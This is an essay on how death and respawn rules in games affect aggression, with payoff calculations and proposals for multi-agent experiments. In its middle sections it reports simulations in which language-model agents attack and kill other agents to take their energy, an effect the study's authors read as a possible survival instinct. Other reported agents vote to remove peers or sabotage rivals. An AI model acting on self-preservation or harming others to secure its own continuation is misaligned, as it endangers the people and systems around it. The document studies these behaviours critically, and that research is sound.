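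A player who meets a stranger in DayZ can die by shooting first, because a peaceful stranger may shoot back and win, or by waiting, because a hostile stranger may shoot first. Under a harsher death rule, the player loses more from either mistake.

Suppose both players would lose the same amount, C, by dying, and neither cares about loot or reduced competition. Whoever shoots first wins with probability p, and a stranger left alone will attack with probability h. Shooting first means a fight for certain, with a 1 − p chance of dying. Waiting leads to death with probability hp. Shooting is therefore safer when

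h > (1 − p) / p

At p = 0.8, the player should shoot if more than one stranger in four is hostile. This threshold does not depend on C, so doubling the penalty for death only increases the loss from a wrong decision.

Now suppose the player would feel guilty about killing a peaceful stranger, and gives the stranger's loss a weight g compared with their own. The threshold becomes

h > (1 − p + pg) / (p(1 + g))

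| Weight on a peaceful victim's loss (g) | Share of strangers who must be hostile before shooting pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.63 |

Concern for the victim can therefore more than double the level of danger a player will accept before shooting, while loot lowers that level. By the loot formula, if both players carry equally valuable equipment and the winner takes everything, a player gains by shooting even a stranger who is certain to be peaceful, unless g is above 0.75.

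Expectations can also be self-fulfilling. If players with no concern for others believe that 30 per cent of strangers are hostile, they will all shoot first, and soon every stranger is hostile, whereas they will all wait if they believe the figure is 10 per cent. The same death rule could therefore support fairly peaceful behaviour on the coast and constant killing at a military base, which matches the different norms that Carter and Allison describe. The surveys show that many players have a g above zero, at least in hindsight, but they don't measure how large it is when players decide whether to shoot.

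### Making attackers lose more

A designer can avoid some of this conflict by increasing the penalty for dying only for attackers, as Naruto! Nigeru does after an unprovoked kill.

Suppose two players carry 10 items each and the winner takes whatever the loser drops. If a defeated attacker drops all 10 items but a defeated victim drops only 5, the attacker gains 5 by winning and loses 10 by losing. Attacking a peaceful player then gains items on average only if the attacker's chance of winning, p, is above 0.67. The threshold would be 0.5 if both dropped everything when defeated.

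The same rule reduces the incentive to shoot out of fear. With x = 10, an attacker risks 10 items and the victim only 5, so a player who waits for a hostile stranger to attack could lose 5 items or win 10. Striking first yields 30p − 20 more items than waiting, so it is also better only when p is above 0.67. At p = 0.6, striking first is 2 items worse than waiting, whereas under full transfer it is 4 items better.

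This works only if the game correctly identifies the attacker. That is difficult because a first shot may miss, hit someone by accident or be fired in response to a threat.

### ARC Raiders and players who avoid fights

*ARC Raiders* is a 2025 extraction shooter, a type of game in which players search a dangerous map for loot and have to leave alive to keep it. At the game's peak, Embark Studios recorded every bullet to find out "who shot first", which produced 30 terabytes of data a day, according to GamesRadar+'s *"When Arc Raiders was at its peak," Embark was burning 30 terabytes*.

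Embark also gives players an aggression rating that affects who they play with. Only fights a player starts count towards it, according to GamesRadar+'s *Arc Raiders makes it official*. If the game groups players with similar ratings, an aggressive player meets more hostile strangers, though the penalty for dying stays the same. A peaceful player meets fewer, so h falls and there is less reason to shoot out of fear.

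In October 2026, Embark tested a setting that let players choose a version of ARC Raiders in which only the machines could hurt them. The studio described a "large and growing group" of players who came to cooperate and fight machines rather than each other (quoted in Out of Games, *ARC Raiders Is Testing a PvP-Free PvE Mode*). Schroth (2026) reports in *Arc Raiders Will Test a PvE-Only Toggle Next Month* that 37 per cent of players want to avoid each other.

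The week-long test recorded more than 30 million matches, according to Radar Digital's *ARC Raiders* (2026). Embark called the reception polarised and had not decided whether to keep the mode. Chen (2026) reports in *ARC Raiders Dev* that the studio worried the mode could "undermine the premise of the game", because the threat from other players affects where people search and when they leave.

The number of matches shows that many people were willing to try a game without attacks from other players, but not how they behave when attacks are possible. Someone who would rather not fight may still shoot first out of fear, and would look aggressive in the data. The test also removed killing between players, so it can't show what would happen if the penalty for dying were smaller. Because players chose the mode themselves, a comparison between the two versions would partly reflect differences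 between the people who chose each.

### Two hungry language models

Researchers can run language-model agents under the same rules repeatedly and record every attack, which is difficult with human players. Masumori and Ikegami (2025) did this in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, using a world modelled on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of agents gathering food on a grid. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying still used 1, and each food source provided 50. An agent that ran out of energy died permanently. Agents could share energy, or attack and kill others to take theirs.

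The models did not train in this world or receive a score, and their prompt did not include an instruction to survive. They therefore had no future reward to lose by dying, unless they treated survival as valuable in itself.

In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy and no food. An agent could last about 20 steps by staying still, or roughly twice that by taking all of the other's energy. Masumori and Ikegami ran this test with eight models, then repeated it after adding one sentence to the prompt to tell the agent it was a player in a simulation game.

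| Model | Trials with an attack | Trials with an attack, "game" prompt | Trials with sharing, original prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Five of the eight models never attacked, under the same rules and shortage as the others. Masumori and Ikegami interpret GPT-4o's response to the extra sentence as evidence that its attacks came from a real survival instinct rather than a strategy for a game. The data are weak support for that conclusion. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition, so GPT-4o probably went from five attacks to one. If the sentence made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8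 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's attack rate stayed the same when the sentence was added.

The original prompt tells agents that they can attack and kill others to get energy, which may also lead a model trained on many survival stories to continue the prompt as one. The researchers saw similar behaviour with softer wording in preliminary tests, so the word "kill" is an unlikely explanation, but every version still offered attacking as an option.

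When food was available, agents often shared and reproduced. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash also attacked occasionally in these longer runs, but the paper gives no attack rate to compare with the two-agent test.

In another experiment, agents had to fetch treasure. The path was safe in some trials and crossed poison in others, which the prompt described as deadly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku went for the treasure in every trial when the path was safe, but in only a third when it was poisoned. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro went every time, even through poison. Gemini 2.5 Pro had attacked another agent to survive in half its trials in a different experiment, so a single survival instinct doesn't explain both results well.

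### More scarcity, fewer attacks?

Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, varied scarcity more systematically by changing how much food each agent used per turn between runs. Sixteen agents, all running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gathered food on a small grid and died permanently when they ran out. Attacks dealt damage and used up one of the attacker's tokens, and the rules did not describe any transfer of the victim's food.

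| Food used per turn | Turns played | Attacks | All actions | Attacks as a share of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 76 | 648 | 11.7% |
| 4 | 60 | 63 | 537 | 11.7% |
| 5 | 60 | 61 | 419 | 14.6% |
| 6 | 58 | 39 | 308 | 12.7% |
| 7 | 20 | 19 | 201 | 9.5% |

The number of attacks fell by three-quarters as food became scarcer, mainly because agents died sooner and had fewer turns. Attacks stayed between about 10 and 15 per cent of actions. Leibo and colleagues allowed for a similar problem in their measure of aggression in Gathering.

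In runs with more plentiful food, by contrast, attacks rose with the amount of food agents needed. In an earlier version of the simulation, there were 6 attacks when agents needed no food, 16 when they used one unit per turn and 22 when they used two. All three runs had the same number of food sites and lasted 60 turns. But nearly every setting had only one run, and two trial runs that matched in food use and number of sites had 58 attacks and 10. That gap makes it hard to attribute the smaller differences among the three runs to scarcity.

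Pasichnyk describes the prompt as free of behavioural hints, although it opens by telling each agent it is in a "survival arena". In another run, agents could reproduce if a partner accepted them, and none attacked in 40 turns. Food use was 2 per turn, as in the run with 76 attacks. One explanation is that killing an agent now removed a possible partner, which makes the removal benefit, B, smaller or even negative. The map and several other rules also differed, so a single run can't confirm this explanation.

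### Assigned characters

In other simulations, researchers give the agents a character, so their aggression comes partly from following instructions. The hunter-gatherer simulation in *Why Are We Moral?* assigns each agent one of four moral types, from caring only about itself to caring about everyone. All agents also have the goal of surviving and reproducing.

When food was scarce, agents occasionally killed one another. Selfish agents attacked each other because they saw one another as rivals who would never help. Agents that cared only about their family sometimes attacked selfish ones first. The DayZ player had a similar reason for killing a prisoner, but had to guess whether the prisoner was dangerous, while these agents could see each other's moral type. Selfish agents survived to the end in only one of the four runs with scarce food, while agents that helped those who helped others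 survived in three.

In *MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), 25 agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 had characters that ranged from deeply helpful to ruthless, and they died permanently if they ran out of water. The researchers focused on whether agents rewrote their own moral limits rather than how often they attacked. In one set of runs, 9 of the 25 agents changed their limits when water use was low, compared with 4 when it was high. As with Pasichnyk's attacks, early deaths could account for the difference, since an agent has to live long enough to reflect on its experiences.

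Ruthless characters sometimes added limits that protected others. Ng and colleagues caution that this may come from the model's training to be helpful and harmless. They would need runs without assigned characters to separate the effect of that training from the effects of scarcity.

### Telling voters that the victim will die

All four of these simulations kept death permanent, so none can show how language models respond to a different death rule. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) comes closer by changing what agents know about the victim's fate. Five agents share a lake, and each needs seven fish per round. In the harshest setting, the lake eventually supports a catch of only 28 fish per round, enough for four of the five. Agents can propose laws and pass them by majority vote, including laws that permanently remove a member.

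Rehm showed the same removal law to eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, and added different notes to the ballot. Support for removing another agent fell by 10 percentage points when a note said the removed agent would not survive, but only three models showed a larger drop than that. A note that the agent would leave unharmed made little difference. Support fell by 28 points when a note said that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning.

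The law had the same effect in every case, so these votes isolate how much weight the models give to a victim's loss, the quantity g in the DayZ example. Most models apparently gave it little weight, even though they reported ethical concerns on more than 90 per cent of ballots. However, voting to remove another agent is safer than fighting it, because the voter doesn't risk being killed in the attempt.

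The wording of the prompt mattered far more when the law removed the voter. In the harshest setting, agents given no note accepted their own removal on 34 per cent of ballots. The figure was 91 per cent with a note stressing their duty to the community and 2.5 per cent with a note instructing them to act in their own interest.

Scarcity affected what agents proposed as well as how they voted. When Rehm gave the group a reserve of 100 units at the start, agents proposed almost no removals and shared out the reserve instead. The proportion of runs that reached the end without anyone starving rose from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent.

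## Choosing, testing and reporting death rules

Rehm changed only what the voters knew, whereas a longer respawn delay raises both what a player loses by dying, C, and the removal benefit, B. A designer can vary C and B separately with fairly small changes to a game.

### Changing C and B separately

A designer can remove B alone by adding a scripted stand-in whenever one player eliminates another. The stand-in appears where the victim fell, eats what the victim would have eaten, and leaves when the victim returns. The survivor gets no extra food, so B is close to zero, while the victim loses as much reward as before. If adding the stand-in reduces attacks at the same respawn delay, some of the agents' aggression depended on getting the victim's share.

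The stand-in has to eat apples at the same rate as the victim would have. If the victim would have picked 0.5 apples per step and the stand-in picks 0.4, the survivor can still gain 2 apples over a 20-step removal. If the stand-in is harmless, the survivor also still benefits from removal by being safer. A copy of the victim's own network avoids both problems, as long as other players can eliminate the copy, a new copy then replaces it, and none of its rewards enter training.

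Removing a player helps the food to grow in some games, as Perolat and colleagues found, so these games need particular care. HarvestPatch, a similar apple game in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021), removes tagged players for 50 steps. A stand-in that harvested as greedily as the removed player would also cancel the benefit to the food supply.

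The opposite change is to pay eliminated players what they would have earned. C is then close to zero, and B stays the same.

Another option is to give the two players different respawn delays. Suppose a field grows 0.2 apples per step and a player loses half an apple by aiming. Red sits out for 25 steps when eliminated, and Blue for 200. By attacking, Red risks 2.5 apples to gain 20, so it needs only a 13 per cent chance of winning to break even against a peaceful Blue. Blue risks 20 apples to gain 2.5, so it needs a 91 per cent chance.

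Both players have the same incentive to attack out of fear. B and C add up to 22.5 apples for each, so a player that wins 70 per cent of the fights it starts gains 9 apples by attacking a hostile rival first. If Red attacks much more than Blue, greed is the more likely explanation. The players need separate networks, or an input that identifies their side, because otherwise both would learn the same compromise.

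### An experiment with eight versions of one game

A larger experiment can vary whether removal is short or permanent, whether a stand-in replaces the victim, and whether the victim's goods go to the winner or vanish. Combining these three rules gives eight versions of the game.

The table shows the chance of winning an attacker would need against a peaceful player in each version. Two players, each carrying 10 apples, share a field that grows one apple per step. Aiming carries a penalty of 2, and the discount factor γ is 0.99.

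| Removal | Replacement | Goods destroyed | Goods transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 steps | None | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Permanent | None | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| 25 steps | Stand-in | Never pays | 0.74 |
| Permanent | Stand-in | Never pays | 0.89 |

The main effect of a rule is the average difference it makes across all settings of the other two rules. The main effect of the replacement rule measures how much agents attack to reduce competition, and that of the goods rule measures how much they attack for loot.

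Researchers should report the effect of removal length separately for games with and without a stand-in, because opposite effects in the two cases could cancel out on average and make removal length look unimportant. Without a stand-in, permanent removal makes attacking more attractive, because B rises along with C. With a stand-in, only C rises, and attacking for loot becomes less attractive.

In the two versions where attacking a peaceful player never benefits the attacker, any such attacks must come from fear of being attacked, random exploration or incomplete learning. With a 60 per cent chance of winning, attacking a hostile rival first is worth about 4 apples when removal is short and 12 when it is permanent. If agents in these versions attack more when removal is permanent, fear is the most likely reason.

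Each version needs many training runs because the agents in a run learn together, so each run counts as a single observation however many episodes it contains. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used 30 runs for each combination of exploration level and payoff harshness. Agents that explored little kept cooperating even when the payoffs favoured defection, but with more exploration, cooperation fell rapidly under harsh payoffs. An experiment on death rules should therefore use the same exploration settings in all eight versions.

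Thirty runs per version makes 240 in total, which is feasible in a fast environment. *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* reports 100 million training steps in under an hour on one graphics processor. 240 such runs would take less than ten days.

### Counting attacks

Kills per episode are easy to record but can be a poor measure of aggression. Suppose ten players share a map for 1,000 steps, and any two players still in the game meet about once every 100 steps. A fifth of these encounters lead to an attack, and half of all attacks kill. The table compares immediate respawn with permanent death.

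| Average per episode | Immediate return | Permanent death |
|---|---|---|
| Kills | 45 | 8 |
| Encounters | 450 | 80 |
| Attacks | 90 | 16 |
| Attacks per 1,000 player-steps alive | 9 | 4.1 |
| Attacks per 1,000 pair-steps | 2 | 2 |
| Attacks per encounter | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Kills fall by more than 80 per cent under permanent death, although players are just as likely to attack when they meet, because each death leaves fewer pairs of players who can meet. Ten players form 45 pairs, but after eight deaths only one pair is left.

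Dividing attacks by the time players spend alive only partly corrects this, because a surviving player also has fewer others to meet. In Gathering, Leibo and colleagues divided shots by the number of steps on which both players were present. The equivalent for a larger group is to divide attacks by pair-steps, counting one for each pair of living players on each step.

Attacks per pair-step and attacks per encounter can lead to different conclusions. If agents learn to avoid one another, attacks per pair-step fall even if the agents still attack whenever they meet. It is best to report both measures and the number of encounters. Researchers also need to define an encounter in advance. For example, it could start when two players come within attack range and end once they have been out of range for ten steps.

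An attack should count only if there is a target in range. Counting all swings would have made Fanti's peaceful agents look aggressive, because they often swung at nothing. Recording attacks that do not kill also helps. The game engine of *Neural MMO 2.0* logs events such as a hit on an opponent, along with the damage dealt.

Another approach is to measure the harm agents do to others. In the 2021 Melting Pot suite, Leibo and colleagues tested trained agents alongside unfamiliar "background" players. They suggest checking whether the background players earn less reward when the trained agents join. This check would also detect harm done without weapons, such as taking all the food.

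### Comparing lifetimes and training data

An agent's average lifetime depends on the other players as well as its own skill, so Suarez and colleagues warn in the 2019 Neural MMO paper that lifetimes are not comparable across experiments. To compare agents, they instead merged the populations from different experiments into one world, as commercial online games sometimes merge their servers, so that all the agents faced the same opponents.

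In the 2021 version, hand-written foragers lived almost five times as long as trained combat agents when each kind played among copies of itself on small maps. But when Suarez and colleagues ran tournaments in which different kinds of agents shared a world, the combat agents had a skill rating of 1150 and the foragers only 900, on a scale where a 100-point lead means winning 95 per cent of the time.

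A tournament that merges agents trained under different death rules still has to use some rule, which may favour the agents that trained under it. Researchers comparing agents trained under two rules should hold one tournament under each. They should also count each group's attacks separately, since a skill rating doesn't measure how aggressive an agent is.

Death rules also affect how much agents learn. In the ten-player example, an episode provides 10,000 player-steps of experience if dead players return at once, but about 3,900 under permanent death. Agents under permanent death also have less than a fifth as many encounters. After the same number of episodes, they might attack less simply because they have had less practice.

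Training both groups for the same number of player-steps is fairer, although the number of encounters may still differ. In 2019, Suarez and colleagues matched the number of lifetimes, which gives more training data to populations whose agents live longer. A similar imbalance occurs within a population that shares one network. An agent that lives for 900 steps supplies nine times as much data as one that dies after 100, so the network learns mostly from the situations that long-lived agents face.

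### Testing agents under an unfamiliar rule

An agent that attacks under the rule it trained with may be responding to that rule, or it may have learned a habit it would keep under any rule. To find out, researchers can train one group with short removal and another with permanent removal, stop the learning, and test both groups under both rules. The agents are adapting to the current rule if their aggression depends mainly on the test rule, and keeping a learned habit if it depends mainly on the training rule.

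When agents are tested under a new death rule, their opponents should stay the same throughout. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) separates an agent's ability to cope with new rules from its ability to cope with new co-players. If a whole trained population moves to a new rule together, each agent's opponents may also start to behave differently.

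Some earlier experiments came close to this test. Leibo and colleagues placed trained Gathering agents in games with various removal and regrowth times, but reported payoffs rather than how often the agents fired. In Neural MMO, combat agents trained on small maps averaged 0.88 kills on large ones, compared with 0.96 for agents trained on large maps. Their aggression carried over to a new map size, but the death rule stayed the same. Kills were also close to the limit of about one per agent, so they could hardly have increased.

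An agent can adapt to a new rule only if it can detect the rule. Before the first elimination, a game with short removal looks the same as one with permanent removal. One solution is to include the delay in the agent's observations, train it on several delays, and test it on another.

The closest studies from 2025 and 2026 change rules other than those for death. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) tested agents in a cooperative foraging task with new goal locations. Agents trained in a single environment failed. Those trained across many environments coped well with new locations, but most did worse with an unfamiliar partner. Only a method that also trained agents with a variety of partners handled both changes. A test of death rules may also need agents trained with varied environments and partners.

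*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) compared agents with 134 people on simplified versions of 15 Atari games. The people adapted easily, while the agents' scores dropped. An agent can therefore play a game well and still fail when a change makes the game easier. The result doesn't show how often agents fail in general, because the researchers chose variations on which most agents did worse and which they expected people to handle well.

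Choe, Sullivan and Suárez (2024), in *Massively Multiagent Minigames for Training Generalist Agents*, trained one network on several team games built from Neural MMO. In two of these games, teams spread out when they had to find food and stayed close together when there was no foraging. This suggests that one network can learn different behaviour for different rules, although the two games also had different maps and goals. Researchers can configure combat, spawning and victory conditions in the software, so they could also use it to vary death rules.

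Researchers can also let agents keep learning after the death rule changes. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) measures how quickly an agent learns its first task and, separately, how quickly it adapts to a new one. For death rules, researchers could usefully compare the experienced agent with a new agent trained only under the second rule. If the experienced agent stays aggressive for longer, its earlier training is still affecting it.

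Agents may keep their old behaviour even when a different strategy would earn more reward. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), a language model has to learn when to stop trying a key on a locked chest and use a hammer instead. Training encourages the switch only if the model switches and succeeds in at least one attempt. Peaceful agents could face the same problem after a rule change makes attacking worthwhile. They can't discover the benefit if they never attack, but they may stop being peaceful as soon as a few attacks succeed by chance.

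Language models can read about a new rule before they play, which makes a direct test easier. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) uses games with hidden rules that contradict what players normally expect. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted. A similar test could use a game in which eliminated players return with more food than they had before. A model that still tried hard to avoid elimination after several rounds would be following habit.

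There is some evidence that social behaviour carries over between games. *You Only Align Once* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B to cooperate in one game, and the model then cooperated in the Sugarscape simulation without further training. Aggression might also carry over, but the study did not test this. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) found that models adapted less well than people to changes in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, although newer models may do better.

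### What to report

Readers can work out how a death rule affects C, B and the direct gain from a kill, L, only if a paper describes the relevant settings:

- the respawn delay in steps, and where players return
- whether new players replace the dead, how soon they arrive, and how often the world is full
- the discount factor γ
- the termination rule, including any time limit and how the learner treats rewards beyond it
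- how much of a dead player's inventory the killer receives, how much others can pick up, and how much disappears
- how long spawn protection lasts, and whether attacking ends it
- every reward term, including penalties per step and rewards shared with teammates.

Papers on team games should also explain what happens to a dead agent's data. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) compares keeping the usual description of the game, replacing it with a fixed placeholder, and leaving out the steps after death. In most of the StarCraft battles it used, agents were dead for about 20 per cent of the steps. The paper argues that a placeholder makes the value of those steps easier to learn, whereas Cohen and colleagues generally advise against placeholders. Leaving out the steps after death brings back the posthumous credit assignment problem, unless the method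 assigns that credit in another way.

### Combat as a source of skill

The right death rule depends partly on whether a designer wants agents to fight. Agents in Neural MMO progressed from foraging to combat, which Suarez and colleagues attribute to competition. Fanti also hoped that competition would produce new skills, and treated the lack of combat as a flaw to correct.

But competition doesn't always help. In one experiment in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, agents gained 1 point for attacking another player and lost 0.5 for being attacked. They completed fewer achievements than agents that could not attack. An attack earned as much as a new achievement, so the agents may have spent their time attacking instead. Combat might still build skill when it isn't directly rewarded.

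Agents can also benefit from competition without killing one another. In Neural MMO, training in larger populations produced better foragers even with combat turned off. A designer who wants capable foragers may therefore only need to increase competition for food.

If combat is the skill agents need to learn, a short respawn delay gives them more fights to learn from. Permanent death may raise the stakes of each fight, but it gives agents less practice per episode. Transferring the victim's goods to the winner adds a reason to fight without keeping the victim out of the game longer.

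A designer who wants agents that don't learn to eliminate others can provide plenty of food, replace dead agents at once, destroy their goods and give no points for kills. The designer should also avoid making survival depend on rank. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), six agents contribute resources to shared projects, and the game removes the lowest contributor every ten turns. The paper points out that an agent can protect itself as effectively by reducing a rival's contribution as by increasing its own. If agents had to reach a fixed target instead, sabotaging a rival would not improve their position.

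Agents trained under such rules may be peaceful only because attacking never increased their reward. Blocking attacks altogether, as Choe and colleagues did between teammates, leaves the same uncertainty. A designer who wants agents to stay peaceful elsewhere should also test them where attacks are possible and increase the attacker's reward, such as the version of the apple game with permanent removal, no replacement and transferred goods.
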